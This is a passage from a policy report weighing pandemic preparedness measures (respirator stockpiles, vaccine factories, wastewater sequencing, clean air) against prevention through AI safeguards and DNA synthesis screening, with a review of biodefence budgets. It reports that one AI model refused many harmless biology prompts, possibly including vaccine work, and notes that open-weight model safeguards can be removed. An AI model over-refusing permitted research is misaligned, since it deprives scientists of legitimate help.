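The opposite failure is to buy a large stock and let it decay. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security held 16 million surgical masks with little idea of how many it needed, and some of its hand sanitiser had expired more than four years earlier, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Homeland Security's pandemic stockpile a mess* (2014). An October 2026 audit found that Canada had not managed its emergency stockpile effectively, according to Smith's *Poor oversight and vague outlines* (2026), and the National Post described the reserve as overflowing with expired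 protective equipment. The same audit examined the loss of more than $20 million worth of medicines after someone left a freezer door ajar, according to The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026).

Expired masks may still work, but they need to be tested. NIOSH, the American occupational health institute, collected about 4,000 N95s from ten stockpile sites and found that some products differed substantially from models on the open market, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Tests Effects of Stockpiling Respirators on Fit, Strap Elasticity* (2021).

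Stockpiles usually avoid waste by rotation, in which hospitals use the oldest masks and the stockpile buys new ones. In 2022 the American stockpile held about 540 million N95s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If the masks have a five-year shelf life, the stockpile would have to use or discard 108 million a year. The whole stock would last the country's essential workers only about ten days at one mask each per day. Elastomeric respirators would provide equivalent protection in an estimated 1.5 percent of the warehouse space that N95s need, but few hospitals use them routinely, so the stockpile would have few places to send its older ones. Walker and colleagues recommend using elastomerics more in everyday work and buying a share of the stock each year so that it does not all expire together.

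Funding for stockpiled protective equipment is uncertain. Walker and colleagues explain that the national stockpile traditionally holds products with no commercial alternative, such as special vaccines, and that its protective equipment was bought with emergency funds that have run out. ASPR, the agency in charge, confirmed this focus in September 2026 in *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions*. It expects states and local authorities to be the first source of ordinary supplies, but there is no dedicated federal funding for their stockpiles. Many states had already begun to throw out masks they bought in 2020.

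Storing respirators locally would clearly get them to workers faster. Snyder-Beattie wants critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours, and a few national warehouses would struggle to deliver 30 million parcels in a day. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that employers keep a respirator on site for each critical worker. An elastomeric respirator takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug, so a small firm could keep its supply in a cupboard. Staff could also try the masks on beforehand to find out who needs another size. But thousands of small caches are harder to inspect than a few large ones. Employers must also normally arrange medical checks and fit tests before they hand out respirators, so OSHA would need to say in advance when it would relax those rules.

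### Mild and lethal pandemics

If masks prevented four-fifths of transmission in the places where half of all transmission occurs, they would slow a pandemic about as much as cleaner air did in the earlier example. But the Bangladeshi programme achieved far less, and five months after it began, mask-wearing in its villages was only about 10 percentage points higher than elsewhere. In a mild pandemic, the stockpile would therefore mainly benefit hospital staff and people at high risk.

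In a very lethal pandemic, the main benefit of stockpiled equipment might be to prevent the "Wildfire" scenario of Gopal and colleagues, in which essential workers die or stay at home. The table shows the risk to a worker who, without a mask, would have a 50 percent chance of catching the disease at work over three months. The 50 percent figure is illustrative, and the table assumes that the chance of infection depends on the dose as in the Wells-Riley equation.

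| Achieved protection | Chance of infection | Chance of death if the disease kills 0.5% | Chance of death if it kills a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.25% | 17% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.03% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.003% | 0.23% |

With a protection factor of 100, going to work during the lethal pandemic is about as dangerous as going without a mask during the mild one, a risk many people accepted during COVID-19. With a factor of 10, the risk is nearly ten times higher, and many might refuse to work. For comparison, logging, one of the most dangerous jobs in the United States, kills about 1 in 4,000 workers in three months. The difference between ideal and achieved protection might not matter much in a mild pandemic, but in a lethal one it could determine whether enough people go to work to keep the power on.

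The stockpile could be worthwhile even if it prevented few deaths. Suppose a government buys 27 million elastomeric respirators at $30 each and 3 million PAPRs at $600 each, and all of them last ten years. This would cost about $260 million a year, excluding storage, new filters and delivery. If each death avoided is valued at $8.75 million, the stockpile would justify that cost by preventing 30 American deaths a year. That is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 17,000 annual deaths that the lowest estimate for natural pandemics implies for the United States.

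Planning for an engineered pathogen changes what a government would stockpile. For another COVID-19, N95s that hospitals rotate through their normal supplies would meet much of the need. For a disease that kills a third of its victims, a government would also want respirators that filter both inhaled and exhaled air, stored at power stations and waterworks and fitted in advance to the workers who run these facilities.

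## Which measures come first, and is prevention a better buy?

Governments can fund several of the five measures, but they have to decide which to pay for first. The table compares them, with two rows for vaccines because finished vaccines and spare factories have different weaknesses. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence on each measure, and are for an airborne disease. The times and costs are rough estimates.

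| | Natural pandemic | Modified known virus | Unfamiliar engineered pathogen | Time until ready | Cost | Everyday benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family-wide vaccines | High, if one works | Medium | Low | Many years | No good estimate | High for influenza |
| Vaccine platforms and spare factories | High | High | Medium | A few years, then at least 100 days per vaccine | $60 billion, then $5 billion a year, worldwide | Some routine vaccines |
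| Antivirals | Medium | Low to medium | Low | Years for a new drug | Perhaps $1 billion per new drug | Medium |
| Wastewater sequencing | Low to medium | Low to medium | High if it spreads silently | One or two years | Up to $100 million a year in the US | Medium |
| Cleaner indoor air | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weeks for portable cleaners, years for buildings | About $600 a year per classroom | Possibly high |
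| Protective equipment | Low to medium | Medium | High if it is very lethal | About a year | $260 million a year for 30 million US workers | Low |

Spare vaccine factories come first against a natural pandemic, and respirators rank near the bottom because many people would wear them badly or not at all. Respirators move to the top against an unfamiliar engineered pathogen, for two reasons. Vaccines and drugs would be less useful because scientists would know less about the pathogen. The pathogen might also be much deadlier, which would give people more reason to wear respirators and put essential services in more danger. If the pathogen were unfamiliar but mild, only the first reason would apply.

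Cleaner air is never the best or the worst measure, so it is a reasonable choice for a government that is unsure what to expect. However, the evidence that it prevents infections is still weak.

The ranking matters less once costs are considered. Respirators and sequencing would together cost the United States about $360 million a year. The worldwide vaccine programme would average about $11 billion a year over ten years, of which the United States might pay a quarter. Buying the two cheaper measures would therefore hardly delay the expensive one. A government could order respirators for quick protection and start work on the slower vaccine factories at the same time.

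### Why the measures need each other

Suppose an epidemic that doubles every three days reaches a country of 300 million people, and doctors raise the alarm when 10,000 people have been infected. Wastewater surveillance would raise it ten days earlier, at about 1,000 infections.

If the country has enough equipment, essential workers wear respirators, everyone else stays at home, and air cleaners run in public buildings. Together these steps lengthen the epidemic's doubling time to ten days. A vaccine arrives 100 days after the alarm and stops the epidemic immediately.

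| Early warning | Equipment | Vaccine | Total infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 300 million |
| Yes | No | Yes | 300 million |
| No | Yes | Yes | 10 million |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 million |
| Yes | Yes | No | 300 million |

Without equipment, the disease reaches everyone within 55 days of the early alarm, long before the vaccine is ready, so the ten days of warning save nobody. With equipment, the same warning prevents 9 million infections. But the equipment only delays the spread, and without a vaccine the disease still reaches everyone about six months after the alarm.

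As in the earlier examples, the totals are too high because real epidemics slow down sooner. The result also depends heavily on how well the equipment works. If it lengthened the doubling time to only five days, everyone would catch the disease before the vaccine arrived, with or without the early warning.

Adding up separate estimates for each measure does not give the value of a package. The best purchase is often the measure that is missing. In the United States that is arguably reusable respirators, since sequencing pilots and vaccine platforms already exist, while the national stockpile holds mostly disposable masks.

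An alarm also has to trigger funding. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund for surveillance and testing that would pay out emergency money automatically, so health departments would not have to wait for a vote.

### What prevention might achieve

Preparedness limits the harm after an epidemic begins, while prevention tries to stop an attack. In the debate about AI, prevention mostly means safeguards on AI models and synthesis screening. AI companies can make their models refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how people use them. In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer.

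The best-known estimate of how much these safeguards would reduce the risk comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey. In a scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza, the survey puts the yearly risk at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent with both kinds of safeguard. The abstract gives the 0.4 percent soon after a figure of 1.5 percent, but the 1.5 percent is for a different scenario, in which AI matches top virologists on a test.

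The difference matters little. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds to the 0.3 percent baseline, which leaves a risk of about 0.4 percent. Removing the same share in the other scenario would leave about the same risk.

A second survey gives the starting figure some support. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which half of the participants completed the core laboratory tasks, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk was 1.3 percent. But their median was only 0.2 percent after they saw the real trial, so most of the risk that the safeguards would remove does not exist yet.

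If each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, the safeguards would save about 21,000 lives a year in the influenza scenario. Even on the lowest estimate of deaths from natural pandemics, a preparedness programme would save as many lives if it prevented about 5 percent of all pandemic deaths.

Prevention is probably much cheaper, though. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its proposals as "high-return, low-cost", starting with funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. If each avoided death is valued at $8.75 million, the safeguards would be worth about $8 billion a year to the United States in the influenza scenario. If that scenario had only a one-in-ten chance of coming true, they would still be worth about $800 million a year.

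Some of the burden of prevention falls on scientists instead of the government. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers, using prompts that range from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics. Over a month, most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37 to 57 percent. A model that refuses so many harmless biology prompts may also be refusing to help people who work on vaccines.

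### Will the safeguards last?

The experts gave the 0.4 percent estimate for a world in which governments require the most capable AI models to stay closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer, and major economies require synthesis screening.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that these tend to lag behind the best closed models by only several months, and that outside safeguards such as content filters do not reliably protect them. Closed models can have strong safeguards, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. But if an open model with the same abilities appears several months later, those safeguards will have delayed misuse by only that long. Even a respirator stockpile, a fairly quick measure, takes about a year to build, so a government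 that waited for the danger to appear in closed models before starting one would finish too late.

Today's open models are not necessarily dangerous. The models in the Active Site trial did not help more novices complete the core tasks, even without their usual filters, although today's open models are probably more capable, given the short lag. Researchers are also trying to build open models that resist harmful retraining, partly by choosing the training data more carefully.

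Synthesis screening should stay effective longer because it works whichever AI model an attacker used. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that access to synthetic DNA is critical for turning any biological design into a physical agent. Screening still has to keep up with design tools, and CSIS warns that a fixed list of dangerous sequences will not be enough if new organisms become fairly easy to design.

The rules are also incomplete. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Violators can lose federal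 funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a future administration could revise it.

A bill in Congress would go further and require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter for mandatory screening, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to want such a law, because they now compete with firms that don't.

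American rules could also have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have their own screening efforts.

### The case for prevention first

Preventing an attack avoids all the deaths it would have caused, whereas even good preparedness avoids only some of them. This difference matters most for the worst attacks, in which vaccines might fail and essential services might collapse. According to a RAND analysis summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, biology currently favours the attacker. Someone who accepts that, and who thinks the worst attacks account for most of the expected harm, has good reason to put prevention first.

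Prevention also has a deadline that preparedness lacks. A government that puts off buying respirators for a year leaves people unprotected in the meantime, but it can still buy them later. A developer cannot take back an open model after people have downloaded it. If a coming generation of models would help novices make a virus, rules adopted a year after its release would achieve much less than rules adopted before it.

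However, not all prevention is quick or cheap. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a plan that RAND published in August 2026, with nine measures against AI-enabled attacks. They include restricting access to some biological data and tools, which Owens points out could slow medical research. The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggests tiered access so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data.

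The hardest of the nine measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). RAND also expects different measures to stop different attackers. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but it mostly cannot stop a state, so other countries would have to deter it.

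### The case for preparedness first

Preventing every attack would not reduce the deaths expected from natural pandemics, for which the lowest estimate is 400,000 a year. Vaccine factories and respirators would be useful whether a pandemic came from an animal, a laboratory accident, a lone attacker or a state, and authorities could start using them before they knew the source.

Preparedness also does not require predicting who might attack or persuading every AI developer and DNA supplier in the world to cooperate. Their safeguards do nothing to reduce the harm from an attacker who gets past them, but a stockpile that covers only half of essential workers still protects that half.

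Scharfman and Strahle expect AI to improve attackers' abilities much faster than anyone can build physical defences, since factories and air filters do not improve as quickly as computing. Their plan also includes prevention, but if they are right about the pace, governments should start building these defences early. RAND's plan also presents preparedness as a form of deterrence.

### What would decide between them?

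Suppose a preparedness programme prevents 20 percent of deaths from every kind of pandemic, and a prevention programme removes nine-tenths of the deaths that AI adds. If natural pandemics kill 400,000 people a year and AI-enabled attacks add *A*, prevention saves more lives when

0.9 × *A* > 0.2 × (400,000 + *A*)

This is true when *A* is more than about 114,000. The corrected averages from Righetti's model are about 50,000 if AI only coaches attackers and 200,000 if it also finds more dangerous viruses, so either programme could be the better buy. If natural pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year, as in the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, the threshold rises to about 714,000 and preparedness is clearly the better buy.

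A new laboratory trial with current models would help settle the question by showing whether AI's added risk is still mostly hypothetical. A large effect would strengthen the case for prevention, but only if safeguards also work on open models. If they don't, prevention would have to rely mostly on screening, and its value would depend on how many countries require it. The assumption that a preparedness programme would avert 20 percent of deaths is also a guess. If it averted only 5 percent, it would save fewer lives than prevention if AI added more than about 24,000 deaths a year.

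The calculation also leaves out cost, which favours prevention. A screening law needs votes in Congress and a modest budget for NIST, whereas vaccine factories need billions of dollars. A government could therefore pass the law first and still spend most of its biosecurity budget on measures that also work against natural pandemics.

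## What has fear of AI-enabled attacks done to budgets, and can it do harm?

Fear of a biological attack has greatly increased spending once before. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. American spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002 and nearly $8 billion in 2005.

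### After the anthrax letters

Much of the new money went to defences against anthrax and smallpox. Emergent BioSolutions, which made the only licensed anthrax vaccine, won a $1.25 billion contract for 44.75 million doses and then a $911 million contract for another 29.4 million. Congressional investigators found in 2021 that the vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget over the previous decade, and that its price had risen 800 percent since 1998.

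The anthrax vaccine was useless against COVID-19. Masks would have helped, but the government had not replaced most of the N95s it distributed from the stockpile in 2009. At $1 per mask, the $911 million would have bought about ten times as many N95s as the federal government had supplied by September 2020. N95s expire, as vaccines do. Koch and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the lack of simple protective equipment had put whole health systems at high risk. They also criticized governments for labeling some resources for natural outbreaks and others for bioterrorism, which can make it hard to see everything a country has.

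Other parts of the effort proved more useful. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to take vaccines and drugs through the late stages of development. When COVID-19 came, BARDA already had a system it could use to fund vaccines. Army biodefence scientists had helped test remdesivir against Ebola before doctors gave it to COVID-19 patients. Even the smallpox spending had a second use, because the vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), the budget request from the American agency in charge of health emergencies, counts two vaccines and six treatments, all supported by one biodefence fund, that health workers have used in recent outbreaks.

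Spare manufacturing capacity had a worse record. The government had paid since 2012 to keep an Emergent factory in Baltimore ready for emergencies, but in 2021 contamination there ruined up to 15 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Spare capacity helps only if the factories work when a pandemic begins, so part of its cost is inspecting them and keeping them in regular use.

### American budgets in 2025 and 2026

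In the U.S. federal budget process, the president proposes an amount, Congress appropriates one (which gives agencies the legal authority to spend it), and the agencies then spend or withhold the money. The three figures can differ a good deal.

For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the administration proposed $2.83 billion for ASPR. Congress appropriated $3.69 billion, slightly more than the year before. The administration has proposed $3.34 billion for 2027. The table shows ASPR's figures for its main programmes, including staff costs, in millions of dollars.

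| | 2025 | 2026, appropriated | 2027, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield, which buys finished countermeasures | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" | 10 | 10 | 335 |
| ASPR in total | 3,628 | 3,693 | 3,337 |

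The large increase in the second-to-last row would pay for a reserve of the active ingredients in essential medicines, so that the United States depends less on foreign suppliers. The reserve is a sensible precaution against some emergencies, but it has little to do with new pathogens. Without this increase, the proposed cut to ASPR would be about $680 million, or 18 percent, instead of $356 million.

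BARDA would also lose its $10 million budget for "Disease X", a name for a pathogen not yet known to be a threat. It would still fund treatments and vaccine platforms that could work against several threats, as well as diagnostic tests that use metagenomic sequencing. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* would also end the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers. Some of the hospital programme's work would move to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026).

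Federal health agencies estimated that BARDA needs $13.7 billion for 2027, up from $1.8 billion in 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The $1.8 billion is more than Congress appropriated for BARDA alone, so it probably includes related programmes such as BioShield.

At the third stage, actual spending, preparedness has fared worse than the appropriations suggest. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled about $500 million of BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines against respiratory viruses, which took money from one of the two fastest vaccine platforms. Congress refused to cut the National Institutes of Health, but the administration ended or froze thousands of the agency's research grants anyway, according to Fierce Biotech's *White House floats 12.5% budget cut for HHS in FY2027*. The 2026 spending bill directs the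 administration to provide the specific amounts that Congress listed, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services*.

Money is also of limited use without people to spend it. The health department has lost about 18,000 employees since January 2025, according to HFMA's *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2027 Budget* (2026). About 3,000 of them worked at the CDC, which runs much of the country's disease surveillance.

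### Did fear of AI change any of this?

There is little sign that fear of AI-enabled attacks has affected the main American budgets. ASPR justifies its requests for BARDA and BioShield by citing 17 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that the Department of Homeland Security has identified. Its request for BARDA mentions AI as a tool for finding drugs, not as a source of danger. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes the $3.7 billion for ASPR as preparation for "bioterrorism and other public health emergencies", which suggests that the older security argument still influences Congress.

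The White House has been more responsive, though mainly in staffing and policy. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation from August 2026, reports that the administration cut back its biosecurity work and later restored some of it. About 30 people at the White House worked on biological security at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Under Donald Trump, at times nobody there worked on it full-time. His administration also closed the White House pandemic office and broke up parts of DHS and the intelligence services that dealt with biological threats.

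By August 2026 the administration was rebuilding some of this work amid growing concern about AI. OpenAI had briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and the White House was reportedly starting an initiative with the health department. But the White House had reopened the pandemic office in the spring, after the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began. That natural epidemic therefore seems to have prompted the reopening, while concern about AI led to meetings and, in November, to the new policy on DNA screening. Neither the briefings nor the initiative had a published budget.

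DHS is a clearer but much smaller example. Officials there told a reporter that new technology was forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). That concern led directly to the department's prize of just under $1 million for algorithms that can find unknown threats.

In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in a programme first published in January 2021. It calls for more investment in AI-assisted surveillance and drug discovery, ways to trace AI-designed genetic sequences, secure facilities for testing AI models, and better DNA screening. The commission cannot appropriate money, and the update includes no spending figure. Concern about AI added to a list that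 COVID-19 had inspired, since the original fifteen priorities already included better protective equipment and buildings that suppress infection.

### Britain, companies and donors

The largest public commitment that a government has explicitly tied to AI and biology is the UK's £165 million (about $221 million) National AI Biosecurity Initiative, announced on 24 October 2026. Of this, £100 million ($134 million) is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement came a few days before the Budget, when the money had been promised but not yet spent.

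The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives two reasons for the lab: AI could make it easier to cause harm, and it could speed up the search for vaccines and treatments. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will start with early detection and faster development of countermeasures.

Press coverage often gives the lab's funding as £300 million, but that includes up to £200 million offered by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are offering credits and access to their models instead of cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Credits can pay for computer analysis but not for technicians, sewage samples or clinical trials. They probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they give the lab a reason to build its work around the companies' products.

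Fear of AI clearly contributed to the British decision, but so did enthusiasm for it. The same package includes money for chip design and British AI companies, and ministers presented the lab partly as a way for Britain to lead a new field. It is also unclear how much of the £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures the government would have spent anyway.

AI companies have also invested directly in biosecurity. In 2025 OpenAI invested in two start-ups: Valthos, which raised $30 million for software that assesses biological threats, and Red Queen Bio, which raised $15 million to design treatments in advance. Such companies will mostly need governments as customers. If public budgets stay flat, their investors are in effect relying on another scare like the one in 2001 to raise spending.

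Philanthropists came to the subject earlier. Coefficient Giving, Snyder-Beattie's employer, has funded biosecurity for about a decade, since before ChatGPT, partly out of concern about engineered pandemics. Donors have also paid for research on far-UVC and other barriers, which governments have mostly neglected. The Cabinet Office hopes philanthropy will support the new British lab too.

These sums are small relative to the change in risk. On the earlier estimates, a 3 percent increase in expected pandemic deaths would justify spending about $0.9 billion more a year worldwide. Even if the British government spent the money for its whole initiative in a single year, it would cover only about a quarter of that. Kennedy's cancellation of mRNA work removed more than twice as much money as the British initiative provides. Other governments may be spending money for the same reason without saying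 so, but there has been no spending increase on the scale of 2002.

The choice of measures is also odd. An unfamiliar engineered pathogen strengthens the case for respirators more than for most other measures, yet the British announcements mention neither respirators nor cleaner air. In the United States, ASPR closed two warehouses in 2025 that had held protective equipment. A likely explanation for the British choice is that people who start from AI look for problems it can solve. AI can help find a virus in sewage data or design an antibody, but it can do little to help stockpile rubber masks.

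### Money taken from other diseases

The experience after 2001 is the main reason to worry that security money will distort health spending. In 2005 more than 700 American microbiologists signed an open letter protesting that the National Institutes of Health had shifted research towards rare agents such as anthrax and away from bacteria that make many more people ill. The institutes replied that Congress had added the biodefence money and would not otherwise have provided it. Both claims could be true, because new money does not take grants from anyone at first, but it attracts scientists and laboratory space that might have gone to other diseases.

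The possible loss is larger if the money could have gone to poor countries. Charity evaluators typically estimate that mosquito nets prevent a death for about $5,000. At that rate, the $221 million for the British initiative would prevent about 44,000 deaths if spent on nets. To match that, the initiative would have to prevent 1 percent of the world's pandemic deaths for about ten years, based on the lowest estimate of deaths from natural pandemics and the corrected estimate of 50,000 deaths a year from AI-enabled attacks. A lab might achieve this if it sped up vaccines everywhere, but not if its tools stayed in Britain.

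However, the British money probably would not have gone to nets. In 2025, before announcing the lab, Britain decided to cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income to pay for defence. It also reduced its five-year pledge to Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, from £1.65 billion to £1.25 billion. That £400 million reduction is more than twice the cost of the AI initiative. So far, global health has lost money to ordinary military spending, and concern about AI-enabled attacks has neither caused nor prevented that loss.

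### Narrow, secret or dangerous programmes

Anthrax took so much of the stockpile's budget partly because it was the agent in the 2001 letters. Fear of AI is not tied to any one pathogen, so overspending on a single agent is less likely for now. That could easily change after a first attack, when voters would want protection from whatever had just killed people. Another attacker could choose a different agent, so a large purchase against the first one might be of little use just when public support for it was strongest.

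Secrecy is another risk. In 2001 journalists revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects. Arms-control experts thought some of these came close to breaching the treaty that bans biological weapons. Other countries cannot easily tell whether a secret programme is defensive, and may start their own in response. Secrecy also keeps useful results from doctors and foreign health authorities. There are good reasons to keep some findings about AI and biology secret, such as which safeguards fail, but far fewer to hide a method of detecting new viruses.

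A programme can also create the danger it is meant to reduce. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a biodefence scientist carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The government responded to the attack by giving many more people access to dangerous agents.

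The scale of this risk depends on the research. Suppose a new programme raises the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 10,000, through accidents or misuse, and such a pandemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. The programme would add 250 expected deaths a year, so it would have to prevent more than that to be worthwhile, even if it cost nothing. Most of the measures that concern about AI might support, such as making respirators, installing air filters and sequencing sewage, do not carry this risk because they don't require anyone to work with a dangerous virus.

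### If no attack comes

Even people who take the threat seriously should expect several years without a deliberate epidemic. If AI raises the yearly chance to 1 percent, as in Righetti's model, there is still a 90 percent chance that none will happen in the next ten years. Voters and finance ministers might conclude that the experts had exaggerated, and cut programmes that natural pandemics justify anyway.

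At the end of 2002 the American government planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox in case terrorists or a hostile state used the virus. Only about 40,000 volunteered. The vaccine had some serious side effects, and many people doubted that an attack was likely enough to justify them.

Advocates make this more likely when they overstate the evidence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had AI. Those results are worrying, but producing a virus takes more than a better plan, and the Active Site trial found no comparable benefit in the laboratory. A government that uses the more alarming results to justify a ten-year programme will have trouble defending it if the next laboratory trial also finds no such benefit.

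One remedy is to decide beforehand what evidence would justify more action. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, gives an example from 2023, when bird flu infected a man in Cambodia and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to alert the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data from the area showed nothing unusual.

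In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) proposes similar triggers for AI. One is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert. Another is an order placed with a DNA supplier for a dangerous AI-designed sequence. Each trigger would have a matching response, such as independent testing of models or wider DNA screening.

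This approach would protect the government's credibility, since it would have said in advance what it was waiting for. It suits measures the government can introduce quickly, but not vaccine factories or a respirator stockpile, which take too long to build. The justification for those purchases must also hold in years when nothing alarming happens.

### Defences that serve both purposes

Natural pandemics provide that justification for many measures. Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, an essay by the organisation's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, argues, as Koch and colleagues do, that a pathogen's origin may not matter to the people responding to it. Nishtar wants regular emergency exercises, joint planning by researchers, regulators and manufacturers, and money available as soon as an outbreak begins. Gavi has already set up such a fund, which helped get mpox vaccines to Africa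 quickly.

If governments follow this advice, most of the objections are weaker. Money for shared defences would also protect poorer countries from natural outbreaks, would not depend on guessing the right agent, and would not be wasted if nobody attacked. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues reach similar conclusions out of concern for national security, because they see broad resilience as a deterrent. Even a fairly narrow purchase can have a second use, as the mpox vaccine did, but it may not, as with the anthrax vaccine.

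Nishtar's essay also has some of the weaknesses it is meant to address. It states as fact that AI-enabled gene editing has "radically lowered the barrier" to engineered bioweapons, a stronger claim than the laboratory evidence supports. Gavi needs donations, so it benefits from a new reason for rich countries to give. Neither point affects the argument about shared defences, which would be just as good if AI added nothing to the risk.

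The practical reason to mention AI when asking for preparedness funding is that health arguments alone have not been enough. Nishtar reports that the prospect of AI-enabled bioweapons got people talking about global health at the 2026 Munich Security Conference, which usually concentrates on war and geopolitics. Defence ministries have budgets that health ministries lack, and after 2001 fear of attack raised biodefence spending more than tenfold in four years. But Nishtar also reports that donors are still cutting aid to pay for conventional defence, so the talk in Munich had not yet changed their spending.

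The reply covers vaccine platforms, surveillance, respirators and clean air, but not measures that only an attack would require, such as tracing the culprit, which have to be justified by the security argument alone. A government can reduce the risk of another anthrax programme by keeping these attack-only measures in a separate, smaller budget and asking whether it would still buy each of the other measures if no attack ever came.
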